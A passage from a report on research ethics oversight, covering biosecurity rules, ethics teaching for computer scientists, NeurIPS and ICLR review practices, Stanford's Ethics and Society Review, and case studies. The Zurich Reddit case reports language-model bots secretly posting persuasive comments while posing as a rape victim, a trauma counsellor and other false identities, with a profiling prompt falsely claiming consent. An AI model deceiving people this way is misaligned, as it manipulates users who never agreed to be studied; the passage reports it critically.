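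That survey measured what professionals knew about their own institutions and how well they thought the rules worked. It did not test whether they could identify a dangerous experiment. Institutions with larger biosafety teams tended to do more high-risk research and to have better ways to report violations, such as anonymous hotlines. The larger teams may have made reporting easier, or institutions that do riskier work may hire more staff and set up more hotlines.

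Like many evaluations of ethics courses, evaluations of biosecurity teaching have mostly measured knowledge, awareness or whether participants liked the session. Dando and others have promoted team-based learning, in which people study material in advance, answer questions alone and then as a team, and apply it to a case. This method resembles the practical courses that did best in Katsarov's meta-analysis, but a good score does not show that someone would spot a problem in their own grant proposal.

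A direct test of whether scientists can recognise dangerous work would mix descriptions of ordinary experiments with a few that a panel of experts considers dangerous, and ask the scientists to flag the dangerous ones. It would have to count false alarms as well as misses, because someone who flags every experiment will never miss a dangerous one but won't help a committee.

The 2026 policy could provide better evidence, since the federal board may audit a random sample of up to 25% of "negative attestations", in which investigators declare that their work is not covered. If investigators signed 1,000 of these in a year and 20 were wrong, an audit of 250 would find about five, from which the board could estimate the total. Unlike the seminars and surveys, this would measure how well people with a grant at stake recognise covered work in real proposals. The policy requires a yearly public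 report on the board's recommendations but does not mention publishing audit results.

The audit is a limited deterrent. At most one in four wrong attestations would be audited in any year, although the funding agency also reads the attestations of proposals it is considering. The threat of losing five years' funding may persuade a scientist with doubts to speak up, but it does not help a scientist who should have doubts and has none. For such scientists, the policy relies on compulsory yearly training, but it does not specify how to teach it or how to test whether it works.

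### A response to failure, or a cost to research

Supporters of the new policy think central review will fix a system that trusted scientists and funders too much. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, describes the older policies as complex and subjective, and says the new one will set a single clear standard under which everyone in the chain must review and vouch for the work. An independent board is meant to restore public trust. The argument applies to agencies too, since an agency that wants research done has a reason to approve it. *Reason* reports that biosafety advocates would ideally put oversight outside the department that funds the work.

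The H5N1 case supports part of this view. The people who had judged the benefits greater than the risks were flu scientists with careers in the subject, and a board with no stake in the work should have weighed the question before it began. The awareness studies support it too, because a review that starts with the investigator misses any risk the investigator overlooks. But those studies are a reason to screen the proposals that nobody flagged, which a higher committee for flagged cases would not see and the audit checks for a sample at most.

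Critics say the policy will hinder useful research. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, supports strong oversight of pathogen research but warns that shutting down such broad categories of it will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training so that researchers can do the work safely (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to chill all research connected with infectious disease.

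*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 as possible dangerous gain-of-function research would stay paused, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis. Scientists object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. As with review boards, these delays are easier to document than any harm the policy prevents.

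The critics complain more about the policy's vague wording and the breadth of its ban than about review by outsiders. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon that the 2026 policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that he gave the 2024 policy an A minus for its clarity but complained that the public would learn too little about the research under review. Gronvall also welcomed the 2024 policy, though she thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. Two experts who usually stress opposite dangers could therefore both accept a system in which the investigator assessed the work first, the university checked that assessment, and a department panel reviewed the most dangerous cases.

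Vague rules are especially harmful when the person who first applies them also faces the penalty. A scientist unsure whether the rules cover a tuberculosis project can flag it and perhaps wait months, say it isn't covered and risk five years without funding, or choose a duller project. Nobody will record that last choice, and the most careful scientists may make it most often. At a workshop on the newer rules, some participants called the rules "paper-driven programs" that did not seem to make the research safer.

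The policy's requirements also apply only to institutions that receive federal money. A university with federal life sciences funding must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but an institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks and warned that refusing may count against it if it later applies for money. Stopping dangerous gain-of-function research everywhere in the United States would take a new law. Until Congress passes one, a company that pays for its own experiments can decide whether most of them are too dangerous to do.

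## Ethics courses and impact assessments in AI research

American biologists must now state in writing whether a planned experiment could be dangerous, and a committee checks their answer. Most AI researchers face no such rule, but universities and conferences have set up their own schemes: ethics classes in computer science degrees, conference requirements that authors describe possible harms, and a Stanford panel that questions researchers before they receive a grant. Few studies have evaluated these schemes, and most used weak methods. But these studies cover people in computing, whereas most of the evidence so far comes from medicine, biology and finance.

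### Ethics teaching for computer scientists

Ethics courses in computing have multiplied. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) cites a crowdsourced list of more than 300, though mainstream computing had largely ignored ethics a few years earlier. Far fewer experiments have tested whether ethical guidance changes what computer scientists decide, and one of the most careful did not involve a course.

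McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, changes the ethical decisions of software developers. The ACM describes the code as a basis for ethical decision making. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

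All participants then responded to 11 short dilemmas, most based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, they could copy work data to a personal hard drive to take home and continue working there, or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests.

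Seeing the code of ethics made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. In the emissions dilemma, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

The study could only have detected a large effect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the emissions dilemma, the code would have had to cut the share of professionals willing to cheat from 38% to about 14%, and the team's correction for testing 11 dilemmas meant the drop had to be even larger. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, which may have made them more careful. Participants only said what they would do, so the study measured reasoning or intention, not conduct.

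Reading a code of conduct is also the weakest form of rule-based training. In Harkrider's experiment at Oklahoma, codes of conduct helped when students used them to work through a case. The developers in McNamara's study had no teacher and did not practise applying the code, so the result is better evidence about posting a code on a company website than about teaching one.

Another encouraging result came from asking students afterwards whether any dilemma reminded them of the news. Nineteen mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers to connect their own decisions with notorious cases. But the comparison was not randomised, and students who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with. Those who mentioned the scandal also knew how it had ended.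 The suggestion still deserves a proper trial, particularly since the Danish teachers whom Sarauw observed had little interest in famous scandals.

Many universities now teach ethics inside technical courses. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, philosophers teach a session or so of a computer science course, on an ethical problem that the course material raises. Evaluations of such modules, for example at the University of Toronto and Northeastern University, have relied mainly on student surveys. They found that students became more interested in ethics or felt better prepared to deal with it.

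Interest and confidence are worth having, but they don't amount to better reasoning, let alone better conduct. Confidence may even be a bad sign, since Antes and colleagues suspected that ordinary ethics courses made students too sure they could handle problems alone. In the pooled evaluations from the sciences, separate seminars had somewhat larger effects than ethics taught within other courses. The main advantage of an embedded module may be that it reaches students who would never choose an ethics course.

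### What NeurIPS required in 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required everyone who submitted a paper to write a section on the work's broader impact. This is probably the largest trial of self-assessment in AI research, although it had no control group.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes the requirements for these statements. Authors had to cover the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work, both positive and negative. The section did not count towards the page limit. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. There was little other official guidance, although the conference website linked to two unofficial guides.

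The organisers also gave mixed messages about the stakes. They said they would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but warned in the call for papers that they might reject one on ethical grounds. In practice, a careless statement had no consequences for nearly all authors. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns separately, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* reports that 13 papers went to the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the section or removed a problematic dataset.

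An earlier experiment in Britain suggested that AI researchers might find impact assessments difficult. A public research funder required nanoscience researchers to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects in their grant applications. Most wrote about fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they did not know how to assess such impacts and felt "out of their depth". Those who had thought about larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields.

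### How long, specific and balanced the statements were

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and half were 138 words or shorter. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, though 74 of the short statements were ambiguous. Counting all of those as real attempts would lower the figure to 7%, and counting none would raise it to 11%. A paper's subject mattered much more than whether its authors worked in industry or at a university.

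| Subject area | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

These differences are mostly reasonable, since a theorem about convergence has less obvious potential for harm than a diagnostic tool. Computer vision's short statements are harder to justify, because the field is behind face recognition. They averaged 166 words, compared with 223 for language processing even after excluding the GPT-3 paper.

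Length is a poor measure of quality, so Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements closely. Some were specific. One team discussed what its method might do in parole decisions, and others described the environmental cost of training their models. In the vaguest, authors named a broad field where their work might be used without saying how the work would affect it, or wrote that the consequences depended on the application and were therefore hard to discuss. Many statements covered technical effects, such as a system becoming more robust, without explaining what that meant for anyone outside the field. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many statements were specific or vague.

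Ashurst and colleagues report that 24% of the 300 statements discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour. Authors seem to have been most comfortable with harms the field already studied. Deliberate misuse received less attention. The word "malicious" occurs 113 times in Ashurst's full collection, so at most 6% of the statements used it, though authors may have described misuse in other words.

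Ashurst's team compared the attention given to benefits and harms by counting synonyms. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Words for strengths appeared about twice as often as words for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude proxy, and it probably understates the tilt toward benefits, because an author can write that a method could help hospitals without using any of the counted words. A fifth of the statements had no word for "negative", though papers that opted out may account for up to half of those. Nanayakkara's team also found authors who described only benefits.

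Self-interest is an obvious explanation, since authors want reviewers to like the paper. But some authors may have misread the task, because funders had long asked applicants to describe "broader impacts", by which they meant benefits.

In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference, the great majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Many described the requirement as a burden. But 16% had asked someone else for help, and some supporters of the rule said the most valuable part was the thinking it made them do.

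It was also a good sign that three-quarters of the theory papers included a real impact statement, since their authors could have skipped it. The GPT-3 statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. A company can do such analysis well by assigning people to it, but most authors had nobody to assign.

These studies examined what authors wrote in their impact statements, but nobody followed the projects to see whether writing a statement had changed any of them. It could hardly have changed much, because the research was finished by then. The statements could still show how well researchers foresee harm. Enough years have passed to check whether authors anticipated what happened with the papers that people later misused or built on.

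### The checklist that replaced the statements

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. The organisers of the 2021 conference said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and introduced a checklist on responsible practice, including whether others could reproduce the results. One item read: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could fill it with more results.

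The checklist is still in use in 2026, and authors publish the final version with their papers. In the version reprinted in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), authors must answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers see the answers and should treat them as one factor in their assessment. Conference organisers reject any paper without a checklist before review, but answering "No" is generally not a reason for rejection.

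Two of the questions concern ethics directly. Authors must say whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the conference's code of ethics, and whether the paper discusses both the positive and the negative effects the work could have on society. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to check whether research is reproducible, answered "Yes" to the first question and added that its authors had reviewed and followed the code. That may be true, but a reader cannot tell how much time they spent on the question. Their answer on societal impact was better because it named a specific concern about the effect of automated checks on peer review.

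*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that such a checklist is long and tedious, that readers never see it, and that it teaches researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy. Some critics of review boards similarly complain that the boards dull researchers' sense of responsibility, and there is little evidence for either claim. The paper proposes a compulsory extra page for an ethics statement, with good examples to follow and a deadline a week before the paper is due. But statements in AI music papers were often shallow too, so returning to free text would not guarantee more thought.

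Publishing checklist answers may help more. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, released the checklists of all its accepted papers in 2025, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) gathered 73,922 answers from them. Anyone can now compare authors' answers with their papers.

### What authors change after a reviewer objects

Conferences have some power over authors because they can reject papers. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes ways to use it: ordinary or senior reviewers can consider ethics, or a separate committee can examine the papers that reviewers flag. Computer security has moved towards committees. According to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), two of the field's four leading conferences set up research ethics committees in 2022. The committees sometimes allow a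 paper to appear with a statement on its ethics attached.

That outcome has a precedent from 2015, when a networking conference published a study of internet censorship with a note about its ethics. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites were reachable. By the time the conference committee saw the paper, it could only decide whether to print it. The biosecurity advisers were in much the same position with the bird flu papers.

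*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring researchers' conduct under these schemes. It studies ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes every submission and its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Reviewers there can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. They flagged 107 papers in 2022, 1,100 in 2026 and 2,498 over the whole period. In total, 1,857 of the flagged papers were withdrawn or rejected.

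The team then searched for later versions of those 1,857 papers and found 446. For each one, they compared the part of the research that the reviewer had objected to with the same part in the later version.

| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

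In the last group, authors had added safety tests, obtained consent or board review, removed identifying details or restricted access to data. The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper was rejected. A rejected author can submit to another conference, where new reviewers may not raise the same concern. GAO got its fake device approved in a similar way, because it needed only one careless board.

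The 17% is an imprecise measure of the flags' effect. Some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons. Some flags were probably unnecessary, since in six of the 25 cases the team examined closely, the authors already had the relevant practice in place. The search also missed projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, and it left out papers that ICLR accepted after authors had dealt with the concern. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate the effect. But they looked at what researchers did once the reviewers who had objected could no longer affect the outcome, and in most of the cases they could trace, the researchers had left the research unchanged.

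Three of the 25 invited authors agreed to interviews. One described reviews as "mostly to filter out papers". Another thought several of the criticisms were fair but that the main one concerned presentation, and cut the disputed part of the paper.

Nishi and colleagues would require authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. An independent ethics reviewer could then check whether the concern still applied. The rule would depend on authors' honesty, but if the first conference publishes its reviews, the second could look them up. The team also proposes an ethics check before the full paper, while the authors can still change how they collect data.

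### How Stanford's review works

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, led in part by the political scientist Margaret Levi, examines research projects before they begin. Stanford scholars set it up in 2020 to assess downstream risks that American review boards may not consider. It can do so because it is a condition of a grant, not part of the federal system for protecting participants.

Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* and a 2024 submission to the National Science Foundation by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, describe the process:

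1. Researchers applying for a grant submit a short statement with the proposal. It names the main risks to society, to groups within it and to other societies, and explains how the design of the project will reduce them.
2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to the review.
3. A panel of academics from different fields, such as computer science, philosophy, sociology and medicine, reads each statement and decides whether it is adequate.
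4. Over one or two weeks, the panel raises further risks, asks questions and suggests remedies. The researchers reply in writing and can commit themselves to particular measures.
5. The panel sends its recommendation to the funder, which then releases the money. If no feasible measure would reduce the risk enough, the panel tells the funder that the benefits do not appear to outweigh it.

Suppose a team proposes an AI tool to help doctors make decisions. The researchers recognise that doctors might rely on it too much, and promise to design it to "augment" doctors, not replace them. The panel might answer that this principle alone will not stop a busy doctor from accepting whatever the tool suggests. It would ask which features of the tool put the principle into practice, and what would happen to patients with several illnesses, who need more of the doctor's attention.

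This exchange resembles the practical courses that did best in Katsarov's meta-analysis, since the researchers work on a concrete problem of their own and somebody challenges their answer. The review is therefore training in judgement as well as a condition of funding. Students on the Oxford course also assessed the impact of their own projects, but their supervisors and classmates did not control the funding.

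### What the review has reported

The review handled 41 proposals in its first year. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) said it had influenced the design of their project, and all of them (87% to 100%) were willing to submit future projects to it. They also asked for more help with reasoning about ethical and social questions. The university's confidence intervals correspond to about 26 replies, so around 15 people reported an influence.

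By November 2024 the review had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in grants. Stanford HAI classified the risks that researchers or panelists had raised. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, and worsening inequality in 60%. Privacy came up in 45%, and harm from errors in the tool in 34%.

Misuse seems to have come up far more often at Stanford than in the NeurIPS statements. The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from people classifying whole reviews and the other from counting a word. The Stanford total also combines the researchers' own concerns with the panel's, so it doesn't show how many researchers would have thought of misuse on their own.

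One case suggests that good questions can be enough for a researcher to notice a danger. A team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. The examples in the review's template helped the researchers realise that somebody could run the tool in reverse to find poisons. They proposed to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this would not be enough because the tool was so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the review for more advice. This led the review to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. In Rest's terms, the template helped with awareness and the panel with reasoning.

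Stanford University (2023) reported that other programmes and schools on campus were exploring the review and that several large technology companies were using it as a model. A Stanford HAI article on biomedical AI mentions a proposal based on the review and reports calls for continued checks on medical AI tools after approval, because further training on new data can make a tool unsafe or biased. The review's organisers have also urged the National Science Foundation, whose applicants already describe the benefits of their work, to ask about possible harms. No independent evaluation of any copy seems to have appeared, though one would be more useful than a list of adopters.

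### Why the Stanford survey cannot show better conduct

The survey recorded what researchers thought of the process. A project's design can change without becoming safer, and "influenced" could cover anything from dropping a dataset to adding a paragraph on limitations. The researchers also had reasons to be polite, since they knew that the organisers wanted the review to succeed and they might apply to the same funder again. Their willingness to go through the review again is weak evidence that they valued it, because a grant depends on it.

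There was no comparison group either. Researchers often change a design between winning a grant and starting work, and some would have spotted the same problems without a panel.

The more serious gap is that no published study seems to have checked whether Stanford's researchers kept their commitments after they received the money. At that point the panel loses its hold over them, just as ICLR's reviewers do when they reject a paper, and authors rejected by ICLR often abandoned concessions they had made under pressure. Stanford's researchers may be more faithful to their commitments, since they made them before the work began, when changing course was easy. The difference between Stanford's 58% and ICLR's 17% doesn't show that early review works better, because the first figure is what people reported and the second is what outsiders could see in the finished papers.

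Stanford could find out more by comparing the risks and promised remedies that its staff already record for every proposal with the papers, code and data that the projects produced. To isolate the panel's effect, the university could have every applicant complete the template but randomly choose which statements the panel responds to before projects receive funding. Assessors who did not know which projects the panel had seen could then judge the finished work.

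### Teaching, self-assessment and a gatekeeper compared

The three approaches differ in who checks the researcher's judgement and what a careless answer costs.

| | Ethics code or class | NeurIPS statement, 2020 | Stanford review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes place | Before any particular project | After the research is finished | Before the project starts |
| Who responds to the researcher | A teacher, or nobody | Reviewers, and ethics advisers for 13 papers | A panel, for every project |
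| Cost of a careless answer | Little or none | Almost none | The grant waits |
| What the studies measured | Intentions, interest, confidence | The text of the statements | Researchers' own reports |
| Main result | No effect of the code on intentions; more interest after classes | Short statements that leaned towards benefits | 58% reported some influence on design |

None of the studies in the table measured conduct, so they give no basis for ranking the three. They do suggest that when researchers assess their own work without help or consequences, a few write excellent assessments and many write brief ones. The British nanoscience applicants had a grant at stake and still wrote mostly about laboratory safety, so money alone does not seem to be enough. They lacked the guidance and specialists from other fields that Stanford provides. This supports combining training with review, as the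 Oxford proposal does.

Timing could matter as much as the gatekeeper. Stanford's panel questions researchers at the planning stage, while conference reviewers see finished work that may have taken a year. Some of the gatekeeper's apparent advantage may therefore come from questioning researchers earlier. A funder could test this by requiring the same statement at the proposal stage without a panel.

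A panel is also hard to extend to the whole field. Stanford's panel reviewed about 160 proposals in roughly five years, whereas ICLR's reviewers flagged 1,100 papers in 2026 alone. A panel also has power only over researchers who need outside funding. A company that pays for its own AI research would have to appoint the panel itself and let it delay the company's projects.

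## Case reports: release decisions and dissent in AI research

Stanford's panel can hold up a grant until researchers answer its questions, but an ethics committee could only advise the University of Zurich researchers who planned a widely criticised AI experiment. They did not follow all of its advice.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The researchers wanted to know whether AI-written arguments could change people's minds in an ordinary online debate. From November 2024 to March 2025, their accounts posted comments written by a language model on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For some replies, another model first read the person's posting history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics to tailor the argument. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and its users did not know about the study. Ho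 (2025) reported in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team began with 34 accounts. Hidden bans made the posts of 21 invisible within two weeks, but the accounts still posted about 1,700 comments in all.

The researchers submitted the project to the university's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences in April 2024, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The Reddit experiment was one of four planned studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. A university spokesperson, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, said the committee had considered this study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants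 as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The spokesperson added that the committee's assessments are "recommendations that are not legally binding" and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project.

The researchers described the review more favourably. According to Ho, they said the committee had approved their approach and accepted that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. Both accounts could be true, because a committee can accept that asking first would spoil an experiment and still want the team to follow the platform's rules. The team admitted to the forum's moderators that they had broken its rule against AI comments, but said the topic was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They first contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators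 told users on 26 April.

Like the H5N1 teams, the researchers had noticed the ethical problem and decided that the benefits outweighed it. A team member checked every comment for harm, but the team still posted comments in which the bot posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that the bot claimed a personal identity or experience in 43% of them. Someone checking for abusive or dangerous text could easily approve a politely worded lie. The team's instructions to the model that profiled users also falsely stated that these users had given informed consent.

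A committee with more power might have stopped the study without foreseeing any of this. The bioethicist Samia Hurst said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she would have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils. She would also have had the team tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She admitted she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist. But the moderators have said they would have refused permission, so requiring it would have stopped the study if the committee could have enforced the requirement.

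The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Later work suggests a less intrusive way to study this. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot and had it secretly argue with some of them about universal basic income for eight weeks. The Yale and Columbia review boards considered the study exempt. The covert arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. These participants did not know about the hidden arguments either, but they had signed up to use the researchers' chatbot and were paid. The research question was slightly different, though, because the study did not involve strangers arguing on a public forum.

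The university first responded by giving the principal investigator a formal warning, but it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee now intends to review such projects more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments start.

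The review seems to have changed little about the experiment, although the public does not know what the team would have done without it. The university withheld the researchers' names, so outsiders could not check what ethics training they had received. The case is evidence against relying on researchers' judgement when a committee can only advise, but it provides less evidence about committees that can refuse approval.

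Still, the Zurich team sought more review than many AI researchers report. *Human participants in AI research* used a language model to check papers published between 2021 and 2023 at two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. Of the papers that collected data from people, about 26% reported independent ethical review and about 18% reported consent. The share reporting review was 54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI. Some authors may have obtained review without mentioning it.

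### Withholding a method and releasing a model

On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had decided to withhold a dangerous result. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

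Staff at the companies made the first judgement, and government officials helped to decide what the public would learn. The statement mentions no ethics course or review board. But the companies could follow an established practice, as security researchers commonly report a flaw privately so that others can fix it before attackers learn of it. Newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, also offered a remedy. The decision therefore required less open-ended judgement than many release decisions do. A researcher who finds that a model can design poisons, for example, has no equivalent standard to switch people to.

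On 30 November, Anthropic had also published papers on lattice cryptography, a different family of methods, which included a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break the current US standards. Publishing that result and withholding the more dangerous one looks like good judgement. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the withheld discovery was new and valid. However, the public cannot check whether the companies withheld the right amount.

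Secrecy about which algorithms were weak also made it harder to judge conflicting official warnings. On 2 December, a notice from the US National Security Agency alone called the discoveries a significant threat, while a statement by three US agencies reported no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), an article on a small news site. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

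The companies also gave up less than an academic would. They got credit for the discovery and kept the method from competitors, whereas a doctoral student who withheld a similar result might lose the main paper of a thesis. Because the two companies had made the discovery separately, either could have published alone, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Their agreement removed that risk between them, but it does not bind other laboratories that find the same weakness, and the companies acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

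The 2022 release of GPT-4chan was one person's decision. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber with a doctorate in machine learning, further trained an openly available language model on several years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism and abuse. He let the resulting bots post thousands of messages on the board without telling its users, then put the model on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models.

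No committee had authority over Kilcher, who was working independently. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then blocked downloads, but people had already copied it. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised a letter condemning the deployment, which several hundred AI researchers and others signed. Kilcher asked his critics for a concrete example of harm. He had a point, because they mostly objected to the risk he had taken. But once a model is public, its creator can no longer control or observe most of what people do with it, so a lack of known harm is weak evidence that the release was safe.

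Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an Australian researcher in medical AI, objected that no human research ethics board would have passed Kilcher's GPT-4chan experiment. Less than three years later, the Zurich team ran a rather similar one after a committee had reviewed it. The committee's power to enforce mattered more than its existence. The GPT-4chan case also supports training, since a university course can reach people who later work where no committee has authority. Training might not have changed Kilcher's mind, though, because he knew the objections and disagreed with them.

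### How much room employees have to act

Kilcher and the Zurich researchers could act on their own judgement, but many people who build AI systems work for someone else. Their judgement matters only if their employer listens or they can accept the consequences of refusing.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people, most of them working software engineers, about their ethical concerns at work, and interviewed 21 of them. One engineer's story shows how much the employer matters. He reported problems and suggested remedies on two projects, but only the first employer listened. On the first project, he reported a possible fault in a construction crane simulation. Several cranes had recently had serious accidents, so his colleagues investigated and found a data entry error. On the other, he had to write software that rounded the coordinates of people's homes,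 which could have wrongly denied them flood insurance. When he proposed a simple fix, the client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

Others found indirect ways to act. A machine learning researcher worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to replace a project to identify people from their faces with one that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person. He told them the team lacked the staff for the harder project. Another engineer, asked to build a system for evading spam filters, deliberately built it badly. A third openly refused to rush out an update to hospital software and told his manager to write him up or fire him, and the company reconsidered.

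The engineers' options depended on what they could risk losing. Some had savings or no dependants, while others had families to support or work visas that would force them to leave the country if they did not find another job quickly. Their options also depended on how much they were objecting to. Employers often welcomed a report of a bug, but an engineer at a payday lender thought it pointless to object to the company's whole business. Widder and colleagues concluded that efforts to improve ethics in technology should help people gain the power to resolve problems as well as spot them. In Rest's terms, many of these engineers managed awareness and reasoning, and often motivation, but their employers blocked the action, so a better course on recognising problems would not have helped them much.

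This study cannot show how common such conflicts are, because it recruited people who had ethical concerns to describe. Newer surveys give some idea, although they cover software workers in general, not AI researchers. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. The survey asked what they would do under pressure to build something that restricted people's freedoms, such as a security feature that could help with surveillance. 74% said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or raise the issue with someone senior. The sample was not random and the question was hypothetical. People usually like to present themselves as principled, so the true share who would comply may be higher.

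The other survey is more encouraging. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 217 software workers in many countries. Of those who answered the question, 38% said their employer had asked them to work on software they considered unethical. Most people who saw ethical problems in their employer's software thought they had at least some influence, though about a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene, and 27% said that raising concerns with senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the product. Respondents came from a paid online survey panel, and people with strict confidentiality agreements may have avoided the survey.

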